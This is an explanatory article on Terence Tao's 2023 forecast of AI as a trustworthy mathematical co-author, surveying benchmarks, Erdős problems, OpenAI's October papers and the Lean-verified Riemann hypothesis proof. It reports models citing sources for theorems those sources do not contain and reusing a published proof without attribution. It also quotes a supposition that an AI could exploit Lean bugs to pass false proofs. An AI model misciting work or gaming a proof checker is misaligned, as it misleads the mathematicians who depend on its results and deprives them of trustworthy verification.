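# Terence Tao's 2023 prediction that AI would be a trustworthy mathematical co-author by 2026

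## What Tao predicted in 2023

In June 2023 the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that by about 2026 AI would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research, if people used it properly and combined it with other software. Tao is a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and works in number theory, combinatorics and partial differential equations, among other fields. He won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2006.

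The prediction appeared in the AI Anthology, a collection of essays that Eric Horvitz edited for Microsoft. Microsoft (2023) invited experts in fields from law to medicine to try GPT-4 before its public release and write about how this technology and its successors might contribute to human flourishing and how society might best guide it. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest large language model (LLM). In a discussion with Tao, a panellist described the core task of training such a model as predicting the next word in arbitrary text (OpenAI, 2023). A model trained in this way can hold a conversation, write computer code or produce something in the form of a proof, but next-word prediction alone does not distinguish true sentences from plausible ones.

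### GPT-4 in a mathematician's hands

In his essay of 12 June 2023, *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, Tao began with the expectation that software gives reliable output in return for carefully formatted input. GPT-4's output was less reliable, but it coped well with vague or slightly wrong instructions and with messy text copied from a PDF. Given the first few pages of a recent paper, it produced half a dozen questions that an expert might ask at a talk on the subject. Tao also used it for casual questions he would once have typed into a search engine, and for first drafts of complex documents.

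That March, Tao had drawn the same contrast in mathematical terms on the social network Mastodon. He wrote that ordinary software resembles a function f: X → Y. The same input x always gives the same output f(x), and a bad input usually causes an obvious failure. An AI tool resembles a probability kernel μ: X → Pr(Y), which assigns each input a probability distribution over possible outputs. The user sees one random draw from that distribution, usually near the perfect answer f(x) and often wrong in a way that only close inspection reveals. Tao concluded that people would have to work with such tools interactively.

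Tao (2023) gave an example of that working well in a post of 9 April. He needed statistics on about 200 speakers at a past International Congress of Mathematicians. The information was scattered across web pages and PDFs, and GPT-4 reduced the job to a few minutes. He could trust the result because he could easily test it, for example by computing the total number of speakers in several ways.

Proofs are rarely that easy to check. Tao wrote in the essay that LLMs could persuasively imitate an expert's answer, but that the answer often turned out to be nonsense. Mathematicians normally get some warning from what Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, call "smell", the impression an experienced reader forms of an argument before checking its steps. Smell works because authors with poor intuition tend to leave visible flaws as well as deeper ones.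 It is unreliable for LLMs because their developers train them to produce text that looks like a correct proof, so a fluent argument may contain the claim that all odd numbers are prime. This is why the 2023 essay recommended reading line by line. The failed answers still had some value because they often mentioned relevant concepts, and an expert could, with effort, turn a failed idea into a correct and original argument.

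### The sentence and its conditions

Tao made his forecast in a single sentence: "When integrated with tools such as formal proof verifiers, internet search ..."

The word "say" makes the date approximate, and "2026-level AI" refers to a level of technology, which Tao contrasts with the "2023-level AI" in his previous sentence. Even so, the end of 2026 is the natural deadline for the prediction.

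The opening condition limits Tao's forecast to AI combined with other tools, so it doesn't cover a chatbot working alone. Each tool he listed makes up for a particular weakness. Search can expose invented references, which were still a problem two years later. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Terence Tao*, from June 2025, he described asking for relevant papers and getting six, of which perhaps four did not exist. Symbolic packages do exact algebra, where an LLM may make mistakes. Tao (2024), in *Machine assisted proof*, described the general idea as "one tool counteracting the weaknesses of another". An LLM can also make the stricter tools easier to use.

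### Proof assistants, Lean and formalisation

The "formal proof verifiers" in the essay are proof assistants, programs that check every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. They don't need AI to do this, as Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* points out. The most important one here is Lean, now a de facto standard according to *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026). A line of Lean code roughly corresponds to a line of mathematical argument, and the code compiles only if each step follows from what came before. Users draw on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

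Rewriting an ordinary proof in such a language is called formalisation, and it is slow. Tao learned this first-hand only after he had made the prediction. As Hartnett recounts in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, Tao announced in October 2023 that he was finally going to learn Lean, and chose a ten-page proof of his own as an exercise. He expected to need a week and took nearly a month. The hard parts were easy to formalise, but remarks that no human reader would question slowed him down. For instance, he had to find a lemma in Mathlib to show that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3. He also had to specify each time whether a "3" was a natural number, an integer or a real number.

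In 2024 Tao estimated that a formal proof was about 20 times as hard to write as an informal one. By June 2025 his figure was about 10, and Klowden and Tao give five to ten. Tao thinks a ratio below one would change the field, because mathematicians would then have reason to write in Lean from the start. Meeting the condition about tools therefore takes extra work, since a checker helps a research collaboration only if a person or an AI can put the argument into a form it accepts.

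### How a checker stops errors from piling up

At the OpenAI discussion, Tao compared GPT-4 to an undergraduate in office hours who can get through a complex problem if someone corrects each step, but whose mistakes compound without that help. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he illustrated this with a 20-step proof, which a model with a 10% failure rate at each step is very unlikely to complete.

The arithmetic is short. Assume that errors at different steps are independent. Then the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Now add a checker that catches every error, and allow the model up to three tries at each step. A step fails only when all three tries fail, which has probability 0.1^3 = 0.001, so the whole proof succeeds with probability 0.999^20, or about 98%. The extra work is slight, about 22 attempts on average instead of 20. (Only the 20 steps and the 10% are Tao's figures.)

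A model that is very unreliable on its own becomes dependable when its proofs are formally verified, even if it gets no better at mathematics. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Tao says that forcing AI to write in a formally verified language would in principle solve "most of the problem" of convincing but wrong proofs.

The 98% figure assumes that the three tries are independent, and often they will not be. A model that lacks the idea for a step on the first try will probably lack it on the second and third. If retrying never helped, the figure would stay at 12%.

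Tao spoke of a 10% chance "of going the wrong direction", which can also describe a valid step that leads nowhere. A checker rejects false steps but would accept a valid one that splits a problem into two smaller ones, each harder than the original. Tao says this is what usually happens when one tries something at random. Suppose that half of the model's errors are such dead ends and that it never backs out of one. The checker then rejects only 5% of attempts, and each step succeeds with probability 0.9 × (1 + 0.05 + 0.05²), or about 0.947. The whole proof succeeds about 34% of the time, which is nearly three times 12% but far below 98%.

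A formal proof can also prove the wrong statement, so someone still has to read the statement and check that it matches the intended theorem. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. Here, the natural numbers start at 1. If the formal version includes 0, then a = 0 and b = c = 1 is a solution, and the software will certify that the theorem is false.

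### What "properly", "trustworthy" and "co-author" could mean

Reading the statement is part of using AI "properly", a condition the essay does not define. Read loosely, the condition would excuse any failure of the prediction, because one could always blame the user. Tao's own practice in 2023 suggests a narrower meaning, in which an expert checks the output and knows what to discard. At the OpenAI discussion, he said that of eight suggestions from GPT-4 for attacking a problem, four or five might be obvious non-starters and two rubbish, leaving one or two he had not thought of. Once, the useful suggestion was to try generating functions, a standard technique that had not occurred to him. A user without prior expertise could not have picked it out.

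"Trustworthy" has a fairly concrete meaning among mathematicians. Tao wrote in 2024 that traditional collaborations rarely exceed five or so people, partly because every co-author has to trust and verify the work of every other. That trust usually rests on what people know of each other. Formal checking replaces this personal knowledge with a certificate, and Tao (2026) observes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that a verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. The 2023 sentence fits this second kind of trust because its subject is AI already integrated with tools, so the LLM may still make mistakes as long as the combined system catches them. But formal checking covers only work that somebody has formalised. To trust a suggested strategy or a claim about the literature, collaborators still have to rely on what they know of its source.

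"Co-author" is the hardest word in the prediction to define. It could mean someone named on the paper or a partner in the work. Tao (2023) leaned towards the second meaning when he replied to readers of his blog a week after the essay's date. He described working at a blackboard with human co-authors "exactly on the same wavelength" as one of the most satisfying experiences in research, and looked forward to a similar conversation with an AI. In the essay, however, he goes on to ask how journals will change their publishing and referencing practices, which makes the first meaning relevant too. In 2025 he restated the prediction in terms of collaborations with AI on research-level papers.

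The reference to "many other fields" is the least supported part of the sentence. Tao gives no separate argument for them in the essay. Most have nothing like Lean, and at the OpenAI discussion he granted that a proof verifier cannot check every type of reasoning, though some of the lessons might carry over.

### Tao's other remarks of 2023

Tao had long stressed checking. In 2014, Hartnett reports, he told an incredulous panel that computers might one day check papers in place of human referees. He also knew the state of the tools when he wrote the essay, having sat on the committee that planned the workshop for the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), which opened on the day the essay is dated.

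Tao's other comments that year agree with the essay about where AI was heading but are less positive about what it could already do. The essay credits 2023-level AI with "promising leads" and an active part in decisions. On his blog, Tao called his experiments with GPT-4 as a collaborator "only mildly promising". He already had most of the ideas and references it offered, and he found current LLMs "quite terrible" at solving a research problem directly. He wrote that GPT-4 was not yet a genuinely competent collaborator but could become one as the technology improved and people connected it to further tools, the same condition he set in the essay. He doubted that AI could check papers for errors unassisted any time soon, and expected progress sooner in using LLMs to help with formalisation.

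Tao did not repeat the year 2026 in any of these remarks. At the OpenAI discussion, a questioner asked him for a type of problem that LLMs had a 5% chance of solving within a year. He declined to name one, saying that "pretty much all speculations would be wrong". The date in the essay reads as an informed guess, and evidently did not come from a model or a trend line.

### Is the prediction too vague to fail?

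A sceptic could say that the prediction is too vague ever to be wrong. Tao himself described this problem in 2026, when he wrote that claims about AI in mathematics follow a template: some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will accomplish some research tasks with some rate of success. The strength of the claim depends on how each "some" is specified. On a lenient reading, the 2023 prediction was nearly true when he made it, since GPT-4 had already given him a useful hint or two. If AI must work unsupervised and take responsibility for its papers as a colleague would, the prediction goes far beyond what the rest of the essay supports.

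The remedy is to fix the parameters before looking at the evidence, for example by splitting Tao's sentence into three tests. These tests are an interpretation made to check the prediction, and Tao did not propose them.

To pass the contribution test, AI must do work that would earn a person co-authorship. A new idea that makes a proof possible would count, as would a substantial part of the proof, but finishing a routine paragraph would not.

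The reliability test measures whether collaborators can depend on that work and how much they must check it first. The system can make errors, as people do, but it fails if finding them takes longer than doing the mathematics without AI, however good its best results are. The condition "when used properly" also belongs to this test, because the expert attention that proper use requires is part of the effort of using the system.

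To pass the authorship test, an AI must be able to explain the work and answer for it, and a journal must be able to name the AI as an author. Klowden and Tao ask who is responsible for errors and who gets credit for insights when AI takes part in research, and note that these may be different parties. A human co-author normally takes both the responsibility and the credit.

The results can differ. A model that supplies the decisive idea in one attempt out of fifty makes a real contribution but is a poor colleague to rely on. Readers may be able to rely entirely on the truth of a long proof that Lean accepts but nobody can explain, yet no human or machine could answer their questions about it as an author would.

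## How AI did on Olympiad problems and unpublished research problems

Most public reports of AI doing mathematics can't be used to calculate a success rate. As Tao complained in August 2026, people announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help. Some organisers avoid these problems by choosing the questions and conditions beforehand. Their tests range from competition problems for school students to questions that no mathematician has answered.

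### AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual competition for people under 20. Contestants are given six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day, and must write full proofs, each worth up to seven points.

Google DeepMind tried AlphaProof on the 2024 Olympiad problems. AlphaProof combined a language model with the proof assistant Lean, as Tao's prediction requires. It treats proving a theorem as a game in which a position is a list of statements that still need proof and a move is a line of Lean code. Lean rejects the move or accepts it and returns a new position, and AlphaProof wins when no statements remain. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how promising each position is. A search program uses those estimates to choose which branches to explore.

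AlphaProof learned to write proofs in Lean through reinforcement learning. Another model translated many problems from ordinary language into Lean, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. Each success became training data that made the network more likely to suggest similar proof steps. Lean checked the attempts, so nobody had to grade them. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) note in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that training on this scale depended heavily on such automatic checking.

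AlphaProof solved three problems, and AlphaGeometry 2, in which a language model guides a symbolic geometry program, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Tao objected on the Lex Fridman Podcast the following June that the computing had taken days, far longer than the students had, and that humans had formalised the problems first. He doubted the method would scale to harder mathematics, but he thought full marks for the four solutions were fair because Lean had verified the proofs.

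### Proofs in ordinary language, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 language models did better without Lean. An advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The IMO confirmed Google's score, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs for the company, according to AFP (2025). The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, cautioned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether humans had helped.

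Tao warned on Mastodon that July against comparing such scores with each other or with those of students. He imagined a team leader who gives the students several days, rewrites the questions for them and lets them use books and software. The leader has all six students work together on each problem, hands in only their best answer, and quietly withdraws the team if they fail. A team that could not win bronze under the normal rules might win gold this way, even though the students would still have written every solution.

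Later results support him. The developers of a program called AutoFyn ran five models on the 2026 problems, unofficially, and compared their scores in different software. According to *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points in its provider's coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn. Only the strongest model, Claude Fable 5, solved every problem in both.

Some companies also reported full marks from the 2026 contest itself. RedNote's dots-note-3.0 scored 42 out of 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*), and Huawei announced a perfect score too. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks, according to *Наздогнав людей* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam. RedNote said the rules forbade human intervention and that it had sent its answers to the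 IMO for grading.

NVIDIA's entry scored 30 points, one above the gold threshold, without using a proof assistant. Its developers published how it worked. For each problem, three versions of the Nemotron model wrote a total of 384 proofs. Two of the versions then marked each proof a total of 16 times. If no proof received 16 perfect marks, the system revised the most promising ones and tried again, for up to eight rounds.

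The IMO's graders gave full marks to four of NVIDIA's proofs and one point to each of the other two, for a total of 30. The system's own marking had put the total at about 32. A separate jury of models, which Moshkov and colleagues consulted after the contest, overrated the same two proofs and reached the same total as the system. The researchers suspect that the models tend to miss the same errors. Tao's 20-step proof becomes dependable only with a checker that catches every error, and repeated marking by similar models can't provide that if they all miss the same mistake.

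### First Proof: research problems with unpublished solutions

A talented teenager can solve an Olympiad problem in a few hours. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses questions from real research instead. The contributors have proved each result but have not posted the proofs online, so the proofs cannot be in a model's training data.

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released its first ten questions in February and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could take part, and the organisers did no formal grading. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that they found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much humans had helped. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked fruitful. This was against the rules, according to *The Future of Math Research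 in the Age of AI*, a post on the blog Silicon Reckoner.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every test themselves. They chose ten problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. The contributors had first tried their problems on several strong models, with a 30-minute limit, and the models had solved none of the ten, so the set was probably harder for AI than a random sample of similar problems.

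The organisers tested four systems that used only models publicly available on 28 May 2026. Each had 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt. The others were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check its work: ProofCouncil, by a team mainly from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University; the UCLA Moonshot Harness, whose principal investigators include Tao; and Princeton's Momus.

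About 30 experts refereed the anonymised answers, with two or three assigned to each. An answer passed if the editors, after reading the reports, judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Fixing a mathematical error counted as a minor revision if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to do it without a second review. The verdicts and costs were as follows.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Total passes | Total cost |
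|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 10 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 | $1,014 (estimate) |

Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one of the four systems. As *From Solvers to Research* (2026) also stresses, this is not a 70% score for any single system. Each system produced between one and six passing answers. Of the 39 answers submitted, 17 passed (44%). Technical faults lowered some scores. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for Problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's side, although ChatGPT alone solved it. Momus's developers reported corrupted runs.

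The average cost per problem ranged from about $12 for ChatGPT to $480 for the UCLA system, though both use the same underlying model and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil passed two problems that no other system passed.

One of those two is the strongest evidence in the batch that AI can pass the contribution test. The problem was whether a certain random process has at most one long-run equilibrium. Its three contributors needed four to five weeks, and a mix of expertise, to prove that it does. ProofCouncil proved the same result in a different way and obtained a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated its proof essentially flawless. A person who had supplied that proof would have a good claim to co-authorship. But no system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry that had taken its contributor, Larry Guth, about two weeks of part-time work.

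The failures matter more for judging reliability. In all five of its unsuccessful answers, ChatGPT supported a crucial step with a citation that did not prove it. On Guth's problem, it cited one of his earlier papers for a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. On the random process problem, it cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, an error that a non-expert would struggle to find. Referees saw a similar pattern across the systems, which gave routine steps in meticulous detail but wrote little or nothing about the hardest ones. A collaborator would have had to check all ten of ChatGPT's answers closely to find the five successful ones.

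A flawed answer can still save time. One referee thought an expert would need between two days and a week to repair ProofCouncil's proof about von Neumann algebras. The contributor had estimated that a strong graduate student would need two or three weeks to write the whole argument. But on another problem, the referees spent a long time on a claim that ProofCouncil had wrongly attributed to the literature. They thought it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

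Some correct answers were still poor scholarship. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof. Two of their answers did not cite him, and the third cited him only as background and did not make clear how closely it followed his proof. ProofCouncil's answer reused his terminology and labels. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they would have flagged such work for plagiarism if a human had submitted it.

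The best scores were higher in the third batch, which the organisers ran in October 2026 with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten problems for $1,888, and that GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system. An entrant built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download and run, solved none. The problems and scoring had changed, so comparing the two batches does not give an exact rate of progress.

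The new scoring rewarded systems for recognising failure, because a wrong answer could lose points while a blank page or an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Anthropic's Siege left some problems unanswered. Citation had improved, but referees still found it adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. They also gave a third of ProofCouncil's answers negative average scores for exposition.

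### Open problems

In First Proof, the organisers know that a short proof exists. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom instead used 68 questions by Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. They gave five AI models $300 per problem to settle them in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. Bloom had picked the questions for their interest and difficulty, and the list excluded any that AI had already solved. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2026) also reported a low rate on a larger collection, with nine of 353 open Erdős problems solved at a few hundred dollars per problem. The solutions in both papers are dependable because they were checked in Lean.

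### What the tests leave out

All of these tests are in mathematics, so they provide no evidence about the "many other fields" in Tao's prediction. Each also starts after somebody has chosen a worthwhile question. Abouzaid and colleagues consider producing interesting conjectures or useful definitions at least as important as proving things, but they say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can do it. Tao likewise regards building theories as at least as significant as solving problems. The tests also reveal little about whether AI could pass the authorship test, because referees graded how clearly each system wrote but could not ask it to explain a step or defend a choice.

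First Proof also excludes the expert user whom Tao's prediction assumes. The organisers forbade human help because it had made the first batch hard to interpret, so the scores don't measure collaboration. One problem in probability, for example, was to find the values of p for which a certain inequality always holds. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a second family that appeared to be new. Its main tool was in effect a case of a well-known conjecture, but ProofCouncil missed the connection. A colleague who recognised the conjecture could have pointed it to a published theorem that settles every p up to 10^-46.

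## AI in research collaborations and machine-checked proofs

In ordinary research, unlike in First Proof, experts are free to help the AI. The evidence from this work consists of individual cases rather than scores, and assessing each case requires knowing what the people and the AI each did and how the result was checked.

### Tao's Lean projects

In November 2023 Tao, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. Their first version concerns a set A of equal-length strings of 0s and 1s, added digit by digit without carrying. If the set of all sums of two members of A is at most K times as large as A, then A is close to being a subgroup, a set closed under addition. Specifically, A can be covered by at most 2K^12 shifted copies of a subgroup no larger than A.

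Tao immediately organised a project to formalise the proof in Lean. A blueprint divided the argument into short lemmas and showed which depended on which. Volunteers chose lemmas to formalise and finished the project in about three weeks. Each volunteer needed to understand only one lemma and the statements it used. Lean checked every contribution, so nobody had to know or trust the person who sent it.

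The Equational Theories Project, which Tao launched in September 2024, applied the same principle to a much larger task. A magma is a set with an operation ∘ that combines any two members into a member of the set, with no further rules. The participants asked whether each of 4,694 simple laws that the operation might obey, such as x ∘ y = y ∘ x, implies each of the others. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. They could prove an implication by deriving the second law from the first, or refute it with a magma that obeys the first law but not the second. They answered every question, with proofs in Lean.

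The developers of Lean (2026) list the project as completed. Their list also includes the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which a team under Johan Commelin verified and simplified a proof by Peter Scholze without fully understanding it.

LLMs did very little of this work. In the Equational Theories Project, brute-force searches and older theorem-proving programs, which follow fixed logical rules, answered most of the questions, and people worked on the hard ones that remained. LLMs mainly helped write routine code. The two projects support what Tao predicted about tools, but they provide little evidence about AI.

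By 2026 AI could do the formalising too. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recounts in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he was working on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when an internal Anthropic model finished one first. For everyday papers, Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can check their own results. This removes much of the extra work that made Tao's condition about tools demanding in 2023. But Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) fear in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a badly managed rush to formalise everything would do lasting damage.

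### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom's online collection of problems by Paul Erdős has become a popular test for AI. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng and colleagues ran a Google system on 700 problems that the site listed as open. The system checked its own work and proposed 212 candidate solutions, and experts reached a definite verdict on 200.

Experts judged 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems and found that 137 were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were correct only if one read the problem in a way that Erdős could not have meant. The remaining 13 answered the intended question, but eight of those problems already had solutions in the literature. The other five solutions, or one in 40 of the total, seemed to be new.

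Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data and nobody recognises the source. The later trials in Lean eliminated the false proofs, but the success rate was still low. That rate is acceptable for someone working through a long list of problems, where each failure matters little, but much less useful to a mathematician who cares about one particular problem.

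In May 2026 an OpenAI model also disproved a much more prominent conjecture of Erdős's, the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), Gowers observed that the model had used some highly non-trivial mathematics by humans. But he thought that no human should get credit for the solution itself, so by his judgement the model passed the contribution test.

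### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. Quanta Magazine later put the number of results at 377 (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). People had little part in finding the proofs. OpenAI said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

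Unusually, OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the figure as about 4,000, so the 372 problems on which the model made progress were about 9% of the total. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or roughly 6% of all the problems tried. The rate is similar to those for the Erdős problems, but this list consisted of major open problems from across mathematics.

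OpenAI withdrew three of the papers less than a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had been checked in Lean. OpenAI repaired another 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. On 20 November, Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed a retraction, while several without one had.

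Someone who sends one prompt and gets back a finished paper has commissioned a proof, and their own work is to referee it afterwards. Tao had a closer collaboration in mind when he looked forward to sharing a blackboard with an AI.

### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

The best-known result of the year came from a much closer collaboration. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In its simplest form, the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the number of primes up to n differs by not much more than √n from what one would expect if each integer x greater than 1 had a probability 1/ln x of being prime. Equivalently, all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. One of OpenAI's October papers had already shown that none has real part above 7/8, which limits the error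 to roughly n^(7/8).

Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student. He modeled his approach on a method of Stepanov's that proves the analogous statement for function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials. To count certain points, Stepanov constructs a function with a repeated zero at each of them. A function of limited degree can have only so many zeros, which limits the number of points. Repeated zeros can be detected by taking derivatives, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so the method lacked its main tool when applied to the primes.

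By his own account, Alpöge saw how to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. This led him and Claude to theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Each lift in a chain imitates one more repetition of a zero. Claude then suggested making the chain about √X lifts long for a weighted count of the primes up to X. Alpöge expected that idea to astonish other mathematicians.

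From there, Alpöge wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He said he had little mastery of some of the theory the proof uses, and that where Claude is the expert, he was more or less paraphrasing its summary. He released a complete argument before he understood all of it, and promised to do his best to understand it, simplify it and write it up properly.

He released 17 million lines of Lean. A version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he thought it would be inappropriate to post something so unreadable. His short announcement sketches the idea, but Quanta Magazine found that the sketch made no sense to experts in the field. One of them wrote that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

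Quanta Magazine also judged that this result, unlike other recent ones, seemed to have needed the expertise of the human who guided the AI. If so, it is the closest match yet to the prediction, with an expert choosing the approach, an AI doing most of the technical work and a proof assistant checking everything. But there was only one such collaboration, and nobody knows what Claude would have done with a less expert partner or with none. Lean can verify the theorem but not who contributed which ideas. That account comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude and announced the proof the day after the company's shares began trading. He called the timing horrible and denied a commercial motive.

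### What a Lean check certifies

Eight days before the announcement, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard set out four questions for judging a claim that a proof has been checked in Lean. The questions matter especially when AI has written the code. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four for Alpöge's proof on 21 November and declared full confidence in it.

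Checking that the formal statement matches the informal one was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement was already in Mathlib and experts had vetted it. It can be much harder for other theorems. Another company, Axiom, has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, he also found around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

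Checking that the code compiles takes no mathematical judgement, but it can take a very large computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof within about a day, and all of them obtained the same file.

A changed definition somewhere in millions of lines of code could make a famous conjecture trivially true. To check whether Alpöge's code proves the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, members of the two communities wrote a separate file containing only that statement. Two independent programs compared it with the theorem that the code proves, and the statements matched.

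Aaronson points out that past bugs in Lean have allowed "proofs" of 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining ones. To check that the proof doesn't rely on such a bug, the communities exported the raw proof and ran it through Lean's official checker and several others, some written by third parties and in other programming languages. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. According to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), Claude wrote the core of con-leche. That would be a serious weakness if con-leche were the only checker, but the others also accepted the proof.

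A mathematician can therefore rely on the Riemann hypothesis without trusting either Claude or Alpöge. Tao's 2023 prediction requires this kind of trust, which was possible here for a proof that nobody had read.

### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Most AI results also come with a written proof, which Lean may not have checked. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is an example. The equations describe how a viscous fluid moves, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. On 8 September OpenAI announced that it can. The company used 10,000 AI agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), and published both a paper and a Lean formalisation.

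*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written proof with the Lean code and finds that they do not correspond. One lemma in the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different estimate from the one in the written proof, by a substantially different argument.

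The researchers show how this can happen with a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof relied on the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². Asked to turn this argument into Lean, the model found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof that Lean accepted, even though the original argument was wrong.

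Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error. The gap matters because mathematicians often borrow a lemma from the middle of a proof. Anyone who borrows the bound with m + 4 derivatives has no certificate for it and must check it as they would a result in any other paper.

### Three proofs in order of digestion

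Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was one of three major results to appear on 20 November. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed them by how "digested" they were, meaning how far people had understood, explained and absorbed them. All three involved heavy use of AI and had Lean proofs.

He put a result on the Euler equations first. These equations describe a fluid without viscosity. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that a smooth flow can blow up, or stop being smooth, after a finite time with no outside force acting on the fluid. They had written the argument in human-readable form.

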